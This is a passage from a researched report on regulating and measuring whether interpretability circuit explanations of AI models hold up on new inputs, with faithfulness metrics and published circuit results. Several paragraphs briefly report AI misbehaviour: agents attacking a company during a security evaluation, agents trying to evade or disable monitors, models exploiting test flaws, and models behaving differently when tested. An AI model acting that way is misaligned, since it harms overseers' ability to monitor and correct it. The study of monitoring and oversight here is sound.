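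The FDA encourages manufacturers to explain a model's logic to users where they can. As in the AI Act, the performance tests are separate and do not cover these explanations.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* in 2024 for companies that want to use machine learning in aircraft or air traffic systems. Applicants define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a vision system that finds the runway during landing, this might include visibility, time of day, camera angle and runway type. Applicants then have to show that their data cover those conditions and that the system can detect when it is operating outside them.

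The guidance also has objectives for explainability. Some are meant to help the engineers who develop a system or investigate an incident, and others the pilots and controllers who use it. Under one objective, applicants should ensure that the explanations they give users are valid. This would most naturally mean valid in all the conditions listed in the system's operational design domain. If that domain included fog and an applicant used a circuit to explain how the system finds runways, testing the explanation only on sunny approaches shouldn't satisfy an assessor.

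That is close to requiring robust circuits, with the expected shift written down in advance. But it is non-binding guidance, and an applicant would still have to work out how to show that a circuit is valid. Under the Omnibus, EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. This would add the provisions on transparency and robustness, but no test of explanations.

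### Safety cases

Aviation and other safety-critical industries often bring their evidence together in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the context is part of the claim, a safety case for using a system in one hospital does not cover its use in another.

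*Safety Cases* (2024) describes how to build a safety case for advanced AI. Developers specify which outcomes would be unacceptable, divide the system into parts, and argue that neither the parts nor their interactions are likely to cause those outcomes. A diagram links each claim to the claims and evidence that support it. Developers can also assign each claim a probability and combine the probabilities to estimate the overall risk.

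Suppose the safety case for Hospital B rests on three claims: its scanners produce images the model can read, radiologists check every result, and the model diagnoses from the lungs. If the chances that these are false are 1%, 1% and 10%, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 12%. Most of that risk comes from the third claim, which relies on the circuit explanation, so a reviewer would ask for better evidence there. A well-made safety case can therefore show that a robustness test is needed even when no regulator has asked for one, provided somebody writes down the assumption that the circuit applies at Hospital B.

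AI developers have started to adopt the idea. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

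The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main proposals, which are for developers to clean up training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests, strengthen the isolated environments in which models run, keep tamper-proof records and monitor agents live. The guidelines cover training but not deployment. A developer could follow them all without explaining the mechanism that produces the model's behaviour.

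By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that safety cases were in use. During training and before deployment, the company also evaluates "monitorability", meaning how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions. This is an important precedent because OpenAI is testing an oversight tool as well as the model, and developers could test circuit explanations in the same way.

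OpenAI already relies on model internals in its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes activation classifiers, small models that read a larger model's internal activity and flag signs of trouble. The classifiers check every token the larger model generates and send anything they flag to automated investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

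Like a circuit explanation, an activation classifier can fail when inputs change, and it may miss a kind of misconduct that was absent from its training data. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* mentions that OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them. Those are the right sort of inputs, but the monitoring systems also read the model's actions and reasoning, so a good overall result wouldn't establish that the classifiers work on unfamiliar inputs.

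In 2024, the AI developer Anthropic sketched hypothetical safety cases for a model whose developers can't rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or undermine their monitoring. One relied on mechanistic interpretability. Circuit explanations would be hard to trust in this scenario, because a model that can recognise tests might use different mechanisms outside them.

Anthropic also includes evidence from model internals in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The list of techniques in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* is based on another author's list, which draws on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Readers need to know which inputs the researchers used to check each technique and how much those inputs differed from real use. Currently, developers mostly decide how much of this to report.

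*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that developers' safety frameworks should meet the social sciences' standards of validity (measuring what one intends to measure) and reliability (getting consistent results). The paper focuses on dangerous capabilities, but both standards also apply to circuits. A circuit that matches the model only on the inputs used to find it isn't a valid measure of the mechanism the model uses on other inputs.

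### What the rules leave out

| Use of a circuit | Closest existing provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one past decision | Article 86 of the AI Act | A check that the explanation matches the model on that input |
| Finding and removing a fault | FDA guidance on planned changes | A check that the faulty mechanism stays disabled on new inputs |
| Auditing for hidden behaviour | Developers' own safety cases | A statement of which components and inputs the auditors examined |
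| Monitoring in operation | Article 14 of the AI Act; OpenAI's tests of its monitors | A duty to test the monitor on unfamiliar inputs |
| Supporting a claim that the model is safe to deploy | EASA's objectives on operating conditions and valid explanations | An agreed test of faithfulness across the stated conditions |

The gap is smallest for past decisions, which each involve a single known input, and largest for hidden behaviour, where nobody outside the company decides what counts as a sufficient search.

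### Should regulators require a robustness test now?

One argument for a rule is that people may rely on explanations whether or not anyone has tested them. Under Article 14, overseers are to take interpretation tools into account, but a hospital cannot easily check such a tool itself. The provider has the model, the circuit and the original test data, so it could run the comparison much more easily.

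Recent experience also counts against trusting narrow tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff saw new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a long-running model, which the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. In November 2026, Anthropic warned that tests with single prompts may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard. Both companies were discussing behavioural tests, which are far more mature than circuit analysis, so circuits tested on a few templates probably deserve less trust.

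Committees are still writing the European standards, and systems sold before the deadlines may stay exempt for years. Zvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Adding a requirement for explanations to these projects would be easier now than later.

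The main argument against a rule is that nobody knows exactly what to require. Miller and colleagues showed that faithfulness scores depend on the ablation method, so a company could choose the method that gave its circuit the best score. The problem extends beyond circuits. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams mapping the features of the same model got different results, and attempts to use these maps for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. A legal threshold based on today's measures might make a poor test permanent.

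A strict rule could also discourage providers from offering explanations. Article 13 covers explanatory capabilities only "where applicable", so a provider could avoid testing an explanation by not offering one. A regulator with limited staff might protect patients better by requiring accuracy tests at each new hospital.

These are good reasons not to set a pass mark or make every company produce a circuit, but they are much weaker reasons to reject a conditional duty to report. Such a duty could require a company that relies on a circuit in its instructions, a monitor or a safety case to state which inputs it tested, which changes it expects in use, and how closely the circuit matched the model under those changes, including in the worst cases. Companies that don't rely on a circuit would have nothing to report. This would still give companies some reason to avoid making claims about mechanisms,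 but an assessor who finds no tested explanation can ask for more behavioural evidence. The duty would fit into technical standards or guidance, which regulators can revise more easily than a statute as the measures improve.

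## How can the robustness of a circuit be measured?

A company that reports how closely a circuit matches its model under expected changes has to choose a measure of the match. It also has to define "robust", because the word can refer to at least four properties, and a circuit can have any three of them without the fourth.

### Four kinds of robustness

The cases in the last column are invented. In each one, the property in that row fails while the other three hold.

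| Property | What has to hold | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness under shift | The circuit keeps matching the model on new kinds of input | Hospital B's X-rays have no stamp, so the model's scores fall by 1.5 while the circuit's stay the same |
| Role stability | Each component keeps doing the same job | The same filters respond to cloudy patches in adults and to the edges of ribs in children |
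| Structural stability | A search on new data finds the same components | Two groups of filters do the same job, and each search picks a different group |
| Local robustness | The match survives small changes to an input | An attacker adds a faint pattern to an X-ray, which activates filters outside the circuit |

The lung circuit from Hospital A shows that testing the wrong property can mislead, because the circuit passes three tests yet gets every score at Hospital B wrong. Its filters still detect cloudy patches at Hospital B, so their roles are stable. A new search that uses Hospital B's X-rays and averages will find the same filters again. The match also holds under small changes, because a little noise on one of Hospital A's X-rays doesn't remove the stamp.

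The two interchangeable groups of filters cause a different problem. Suppose a later layer uses whichever group has the stronger signal, so that either group can reproduce the model's scores by itself. A circuit with only one group will predict the model's scores well at any hospital. But if an engineer disables that group to remove a fault, the other takes over. If the filters change roles in children, the circuit still predicts the scores, but the statement that it "looks for cloudy patches" is false for those patients.

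Most of the measures below concern faithfulness under shift, the property that matters most for monitoring and safety claims.

### Matching the model or getting the right answer

Suppose the pneumonia model correctly diagnoses 800 of 1,000 X-rays, and a circuit correctly diagnoses the same 800 plus about 100 that the model gets wrong. With a task accuracy of about 90%, the circuit might make a better diagnostic tool than the model. But an auditor wants to know why the model makes its 200 mistakes, and the circuit can't explain about 100 of them because it gives a different answer on those X-rays.

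Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that the circuit and the model give the same answers either. If each is right 90% of the time, they may make the same mistakes or entirely different ones, so on a yes-or-no diagnosis they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of X-rays. If both accuracies fall to 70% at a new hospital, the upper limit rises to 60%. Task accuracy is therefore least informative about faithfulness when a shift has made the model worse, which is when people most need an explanation.

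### The main measures

The general form of the logit-difference ratio subtracts the same baseline from the circuit's result and the model's:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the circuit's average logit difference, $m(M)$ is the full model's and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average with everything ablated. The ideal value is still 1. Because the formula averages before it divides, opposite errors can cancel. Suppose $m(\varnothing)$ is 0 and the model's logit difference is 4 on each of two sentences. A circuit with differences of 8 and 0 gets a score of 1 without matching the model on either sentence.

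KL divergence avoids this, because it is never negative:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_t p_M(t)\,\log\frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)}$$

The sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and $p_M(t)$ and $p_C(t)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give it. If the model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and the circuit does the reverse, the divergence is about 1.76. The divergence has no maximum, and it grows very large when the circuit gives a probability near zero to a token that the model makes likely. It also counts differences that may have nothing to do with the task. For example, a circuit meant to explain the choice between two names scores worse if its probability for "them" differs from the model's.

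A hospital would probably find the share of inputs with different answers easiest to use:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_M(x_i) \neq \hat{y}_C(x_i)\right]$$

where $\hat{y}_M(x_i)$ and $\hat{y}_C(x_i)$ are the answers on input $x_i$, and the bracket counts 1 if they differ and 0 if not. The drawback is that $d$ ignores confidence. If the model gives a patient a 51% chance of pneumonia and the circuit gives 99%, they count as agreeing.

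Researchers can compute any of these on the old inputs and again on the new ones to measure faithfulness under shift. The other three properties need different measures. For structural stability, the usual one is the Jaccard overlap between two circuits $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 of them have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. Whether this is high depends on the circuits' size relative to the model. Two random 100-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would share less than one edge on average, but two random circuits that each contain half the model's edges would have an overlap of about 0.33. The overlap also depends on whether researchers compare edges or the components where the edges start.

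To test roles, researchers can write a simple program that they think the model follows, then swap values in both. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests two-digit addition this way. A program that computes 17 + 25 carries a 1 from the units column. If a researcher replaces that 1 with the 0 from 30 + 47, the program returns 32 instead of 42. The researcher then makes the same swap in the part of the model that is supposed to store the carried digit, and checks whether the model also answers 32. The score is the share of swaps for which the program and the model agree. The best score for the carried digit was 65% in Llama-3.1 8B and no better than chance in Gemma-2 2B. Comparing such scores on old and new inputs would measure role stability. However, Mueller and colleagues discard every input the model gets wrong, so their scores don't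 cover its mistakes.

Local robustness is about the largest mismatch within a small distance $b$ of an input:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le b} \left| M(x+\delta) - C(x+\delta) \right|$$

A researcher can search for a harmful change $\delta$, but only a proof can show that none exists. The formula also suits images better than text, because a sentence has no small change as natural as slightly brightening an X-ray.

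### Averages and the worst inputs

The average mismatch between a circuit and the model can be low even if the mismatch is large on a few inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend also looking at high percentiles of the mismatch. If the 99th percentile of the KL divergence is 2.3, the divergence exceeds 2.3 on at most 1% of inputs.

Nobody can find the true percentile without testing every input, but a random sample can give an upper bound that is probably correct. Researchers measure the mismatch on $n$ inputs, sort the results from smallest to largest, and take the one at position $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$. Here $p$ is the percentile they want, written as a fraction, and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin that moves them further up the list. The resulting value $\hat{x}_p$ falls short of the true percentile $x_p$ only if at least $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$ of the sampled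 inputs came from below $x_p$. Each input has a probability $p$ of doing so, which gives

$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F\left(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\right)$$

where $F(k; n, p)$ is the binomial probability of at most $k$ successes in $n$ attempts.

For the 99th percentile, with a margin of 0.005 and 95% confidence, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 samples are enough. The researcher would report the sixth-largest mismatch among them. Running this many samples takes little compute for most models. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard approximation, would require 59,915 samples instead of the 1,049 given by the exact formula. A stricter guarantee, for the 99.9th percentile with a margin of 0.0005 and 99.9% confidence, requires 31,236 samples.

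The bound doesn't limit how bad the mismatch is on the remaining 1% of inputs. For a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year, that is up to 1,000 X-rays. The samples also have to be independent. In their main experiments, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined 1,000 sentences with 1,000 corrupted prompts to get a million pairs, but many pairs share a sentence. They suggest counting the pairs as only 1,000 samples, which gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile. Most importantly for distribution shift, the bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the sample.

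### From test inputs to inputs in use

Suppose a circuit gives a different diagnosis from the model on half of children's X-rays but agrees with it on all adults' X-rays. If children make up 1% of the test X-rays, the average mismatch is only 0.5%, and the 99th percentile is zero. At another hospital, where 30% of patients are children, the average mismatch is 15%, although neither the model nor the circuit has changed.

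Two general bounds limit how much worse things can get. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in testing, $q(x)$ its probability in use, and $\ell(x)$ the mismatch, which lies between 0 and 1. If no input is more than $r$ times as common in use as in testing, then $q(x) \le r\,p(x)$ for every $x$, and so

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x) \;\le\; r \sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x)$$

This is the density-ratio bound. Children's X-rays are 30 times as common at the new hospital, so the average mismatch there is at most 30 × 0.5% = 15%. The bound is exact here because every mismatch is in the group that grew the most.

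The other bound uses the total variation distance, which is the share of test inputs one would have to replace to get the mix found in use. It follows from subtracting one average from the other:

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x) - \sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x) \;\le \sum_{x:\,q(x)>p(x)} \left(q(x)-p(x)\right)$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which here is 30% − 1% = 29%. The average mismatch is therefore at most 0.5% + 29% = 29.5%. This bound is nearly double the true figure because it allows for a mismatch on every additional children's X-ray, although the circuit fails on only half of them.

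Total variation gives a tighter bound when a tiny group becomes many times larger but stays small. If a group grows from 0.001% of inputs to 1%, the density ratio is 1,000 and the first bound is 500%, which is useless, while the total variation bound is about 1.5%. However, the total variation bound requires a measure with a maximum, such as the share of inputs with different answers. KL divergence has no maximum, so only the density ratio bound works with it.

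Neither bound helps with inputs absent from testing. If $p(x)$ is zero and $q(x)$ isn't, no finite $r$ exists. The total variation bound still holds, but it treats every new input as a complete mismatch. All of Hospital A's X-rays have a stamp and none of Hospital B's do, so the total variation distance between them is 100%, and the circuit could be wrong about every patient without violating the bound.

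A company would do better to test each group separately, because a random sample of 1,049 X-rays would include only about ten from children. If the company tested 1,000 X-rays from children and 1,000 from adults, it could estimate the mismatch for any mix of the two, as long as the children at the new hospital resemble those in the test.

### How the ablation changes the score

All the measures of mismatch compare the model with an isolated circuit, whose output depends on how researchers ablate everything else. Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers have to make:

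- how finely to divide the model into components
- whether to ablate whole components or single edges
- what to replace their outputs with
- whether to do this at every token or only at particular ones
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore clean outputs to a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

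These choices can greatly change how good a circuit appears. Wang and colleagues got their 87% for the IOI circuit by mean-ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges, and only at the tokens where the circuit doesn't use them, the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because ablating edges in this way is the closest test of what Wang and colleagues claimed. Resample ablation generally gave lower scores than mean ablation, and using more sentences to compute the mean gave higher scores.

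The result also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then divided, but one could instead compute a ratio for each sentence and average the ratios. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 98%, while averaging the ratios gives 538%, because the model's small logit difference on the second sentence makes that sentence's ratio 1,000%. In the real data, a few sentences had ratios of tens of thousands of percent.

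Some of this is more than measurement noise, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position in a text, the model computes what share of the characters so far are x. It needs to know the position, which it gets through one edge. Zero ablation of that edge destroys the information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with its value from another text, where the positions are the same, so nothing changes and the edge doesn't belong. Both answers are correct, but only zero ablation treats finding the position as part of the task. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three automated methods they tried found it perfectly.

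A fair test of faithfulness under shift therefore has to use the same ablation on the old and new inputs. If a circuit scores 87% on the old inputs with mean ablation and 60% on the new ones with resample ablation, the change of ablation may explain the whole drop. For mean ablation, a careful report would give results using averages from the old inputs and results using averages from the new ones, since the new averages can hide the fact that a circuit leaves out something like the stamp filters.

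The choice of corrupted prompts matters just as much. The IOI circuit's average KL divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59 when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso required each corrupted prompt to mention the same place and object as the original sentence.

### Comparing a circuit with chance

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for this purpose. They applied them to two circuits in compiled transformers and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones: IOI (indirect object identification), greater-than (completing years), induction (repeating earlier text) and docstring (documenting Python code).

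Three of their tests are deliberately strict. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to do better on a random input. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score on the task minus the model's, the circuit passes unless the data contradict

$$\left|\Pr(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon$$

with $\epsilon$ set to 0.1. In the independence test, Shi and colleagues remove the circuit and check whether the performance of what is left still has any statistical relationship to the full model's. In the minimality test, they look for edges the circuit doesn't need. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one edge of that path and record how much the output changes. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it makes no more difference than this.

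| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small, IOI and greater-than, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy models.

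The discovered circuits did much better in a more lenient test, in which Shi and colleagues compared each circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits of various sizes. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, so researchers have clearly found something real.

A circuit can pass the strict tests and still be flawed. The equivalence test compares the circuit's task performance with the model's, so a circuit could pass by doing much better than the model on half the inputs and much worse on the other half, without matching it on any of them. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests whenever there is too little data to detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often this happens.

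They also used each circuit's original experimental setup, so their results don't cover distribution shift. But the comparison with random circuits would be easy to repeat on new inputs. If a circuit no longer outperformed random circuits of the same size on those inputs, there would be little reason to think it explains how the model handles them.

### What the main benchmark measures

MIB is the closest thing the field has to a standard test. It compares methods for finding circuits on four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues argue that earlier researchers had used the word "faithfulness" for two different goals, namely finding the components that help a model do a task and finding all those that affect how it does the task. They therefore split it into two scores:

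$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|\,dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit a method produces when allowed to keep a fraction $k$ of the model's edges, and $f$ is the logit-difference ratio. A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, and the ideal circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0.

Only CMD measures how well a circuit explains the model. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, the EAP-IG method had the best CPR, at 3.20. Averaged over all circuit sizes, its circuits' output favored the correct name about three times as strongly as the model's did. Its CMD was also good, at 0.04, but that score was for different circuits. Mueller and colleagues build circuits for CPR from the edges that help most, and circuits for CMD from the edges with the largest effects in either direction. Only the CMD circuits could include components like the negative name movers.

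A low CMD also doesn't establish that a method works for circuits small enough for people to understand. CMD gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so circuits with more than half of the edges get half of the weight. A method whose circuits explained nothing at up to 1% of the edges, and matched the full model perfectly from 2% upwards, would have a CMD of about 0.015. That is lower than the 0.03 that EAP-IG scores on IOI in GPT-2 small, where random circuits score 0.75. In GPT-2 small, 1% of the edges is about 325, far more than the 68 in the greater-than circuit that ACDC found.

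MIB includes a mild distribution shift. Mueller and colleagues wrote 43 IOI templates and split the templates, names, objects and places so that the hidden test set shares none of them with the data used to find circuits. This checks whether a circuit has merely overfit to certain words. The shift doesn't include new sentence structures, another language or a change in how common different kinds of text are. The circuit scores are averages, which can hide rare failures, and they don't measure role stability or structural stability.

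There is also no automated way to check for missing components in ordinary models, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows the correct circuit. They included one small model that they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. On that model, the best method had an AUC of 0.81 for distinguishing the true circuit's edges from the others.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later competition that compared eight new methods from three teams on MIB's hidden test sets. One team averaged the edge scores from four methods, which raised the CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. The higher score therefore came from circuits that exaggerated the model's preference even more, while the team's CMD stayed at 0.03.

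Another team noticed that EAP-IG can give the same edge a positive score on some examples of a task and a negative score on others. They recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training data and discarded edges whose sign kept changing. This filtering and two other changes to how they selected edges gave some of the best CMD scores in the competition, including 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, their CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best existing method.

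Arad and colleagues suggest that discarding the unstable edges may make a circuit behave more like the whole model, and they would like to see the methods compared on more finely divided sets of inputs. That comparison would be useful for assessing robustness, because an edge that helps on some sentences and hurts on others may have no average effect on the test set but a large one when the mix of sentences changes.

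## Do published circuits still match the model on new kinds of input?

Published circuits often fail to match the model on new kinds of input. Since 2024, researchers have tested fixed circuits on new inputs for about half a dozen tasks, and a typical circuit matches the model on some variants of its task but not on others. The 2024 tests used GPT-2 small and smaller models. Tests from 2026 include models with 8 billion parameters, and some of the circuits in those models still matched them well on new inputs.

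### Failures on the original task

A circuit can fail badly even when the task stays the same. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and a docstring circuit in a four-layer attention-only model. In the docstring task, the model reads the start of a Python function's documentation and predicts which parameter comes next. They measured each circuit's KL divergence from the model under resample ablation, across a million pairs of ordinary and corrupted prompts. They then repeated the test with corrupted prompts closer to those in the original studies.

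| Circuit | Corrupted prompts | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| IOI | Matched, as in the original work | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Matched, as in the original work | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Matched, as in the original work | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

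If the model gives the next word a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that word a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 means that it gives 0.6%.

The tests in the top half of the table are harsher than those in the original studies, where corrupted IOI prompts changed only the names. Here the place and object could change too. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that this shouldn't matter, because the circuit's supposed mechanism doesn't use the place or the object. But in eight of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's top prediction was "them" rather than a name, and the original study never claimed to explain why the model predicts a name at all.

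In the other two of those ten pairs, the circuit's top prediction was the right name, but the reported divergences are above 13. A circuit with the same top prediction as such a confident model could hardly diverge from it that much, so either the listed answers or the listed divergences are probably wrong. The examples with matched prompts, in the bottom half of the table, don't have this problem and are therefore more reliable.

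The IOI circuit's average divergence from the model is fairly low, but the maximum is 15 times higher, and the worst failures are in the behavior the circuit is supposed to explain. In all ten of the worst matched pairs, the model's output was the recipient's name and the circuit's was the giver's. In one of them, Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model's answer was "Stephen", but the circuit's output strongly favored "Jacob".

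Many of the sentences on which the circuit matches the model worst mention a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. Their results grouped by object support this, since the circuit does especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace". However, their sentences used only eight objects, and four of the ten worst pairs in the harsher test involved a basketball. The romantic explanation is therefore a guess, and testing it would require trying more objects and looking for the components.

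In the harsher test of the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit output "file" in all seven, although the function it was meant to complete had no such parameter. Components outside the circuit evidently carry information that affects the answer.

The greater-than circuit did best under both kinds of pairing, and its worst cases were predictable. If a war begins in 1694, only the endings 95 to 99 are valid, but a corrupted prompt with the year 1601 allows almost any ending. If the model spread its prediction evenly over the five valid endings and the circuit spread its own over all 98 endings above 01, the divergence would be about 3 even without any odd behaviour. With matched prompts, the circuit's most likely ending was valid in each of the ten worst cases, though it was not always the same as the model's.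 For a sanction that began in 1520, the model's most likely ending was 30 and the circuit's was 21.

### Repeating both names

These tests kept the original sentence patterns. Nainani and colleagues changed the patterns so that the three-step procedure, which discards any repeated name, should fail. Their DoubleIO prompts add a sentence such as "Mary was happy", so both names occur twice. Their TripleIO prompts add a second sentence about Mary, so the correct name occurs three times and the wrong one twice. The team ran the full model and the unchanged circuit on 200 prompts of each type.

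| Prompts | Faithfulness | Circuit's logit difference | Model's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 0.895 | 3.119 | 3.484 |
| DoubleIO | 1.285 | 2.722 | 2.118 |
| TripleIO | 2.586 | 3.174 | 1.227 |

The model does worse on the new prompts. Its average logit difference corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name on the original sentences, but only 3.4 to 1 on TripleIO. The circuit's odds are about 23 to 1 on the original sentences and 24 to 1 on TripleIO. On TripleIO, the circuit therefore does much better than the model it is meant to explain, even though it should have failed.

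Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation and named the effect "S2 Hacking", after the second occurrence of the subject, John in this example.

1. In the original sentences, only John occurs twice. The discoverers therefore found that the heads that detect repetition matter at the second "John", and they included only the paths from that word.
2. To run the circuit alone, a researcher mean-ablates every other path. On a DoubleIO prompt, this includes the paths that would report the second "Mary".
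3. In the full model, both repetitions get through. One of the S-inhibition heads, which turn the name movers away from a repeated name, attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John".
4. In the circuit, the report about "Mary" is missing, so the same head attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary".
5. The name movers turn away from "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

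The hard part of a DoubleIO prompt is selecting which repeated name to suppress. The researcher makes this choice for the model by marking the second "John" as the word whose paths the ablation keeps. "John" is always the wrong answer, so the ablation removes the evidence that lowers the model's confidence in the right answer and leaves only the evidence for it. The original tests didn't reveal this because their sentences repeat only one name.

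*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also describes a circuit that outperforms its model. On their own, the circuit's 189 attention heads are better than the intact model at picking up a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. Removing some of the other heads improved performance, so the circuit may do better because it leaves out heads that work against the correct answer. As with the IOI circuit, using it to predict the model's performance would give an overestimate.

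### Did the IOI circuit generalise?

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the original circuit generalized surprisingly well to the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts. They searched for new circuits on these prompts with the original path-patching method, and both searches found the same 26 heads and all 110 original edges. The DoubleIO circuit added 10 edges to carry information from the second "Mary", and the TripleIO circuit added 20, which gives edge overlaps of 92% and 85% with the original. Most of the heads also kept their roles.

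This is good evidence that GPT-2 small doesn't switch to a completely different mechanism when someone adds a sentence about Mary. The circuit has fairly good structural stability and role stability under this shift.

The published circuit does not stay faithful when the inputs change. Someone who had only that circuit would wrongly predict that GPT-2 small handles TripleIO prompts about as well as the original ones. A slightly larger circuit would have worked, but the extra edges came from a search on the new prompts, so a user who doesn't have those prompts can't know which edges to add.

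The larger circuits aren't very accurate either. Their faithfulness is 0.77 on DoubleIO and 0.79 on TripleIO, where a score of 1 would match the full model. The TripleIO score is much closer to 1 than the previous 2.586, but the DoubleIO score has only gone from 0.29 too high to 0.23 too low.

Although the circuit failed the test on prompts outside its discovery set, the test also showed that GPT-2 small does better when the correct name comes first in the sentence. The three-step procedure omits this effect. Nainani and colleagues link it to one of the previous token heads, which mostly attends to whichever name appears first.

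### Why a match on familiar inputs can mislead

The experiments in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* simplified what happens inside one component of a model without removing any components. They don't test circuits, which simplify a model by leaving components out. But the models were small and trained for the experiments, so the researchers knew exactly how the test inputs differed from the training data.

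In the main experiment, two-layer transformers learned to close brackets in the right order, as in "{[()]}". The 200,000 training sequences had 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The researchers then simplified the attention head in the second layer, which finds the opening bracket that still needs closing. They tried three simplifications:

- keeping only a few directions of the vectors that determine where the head attends, chosen because those vectors vary most along them
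- sorting those vectors into clusters and replacing each with the centre of its cluster
- making the head attend only to the token with the highest score

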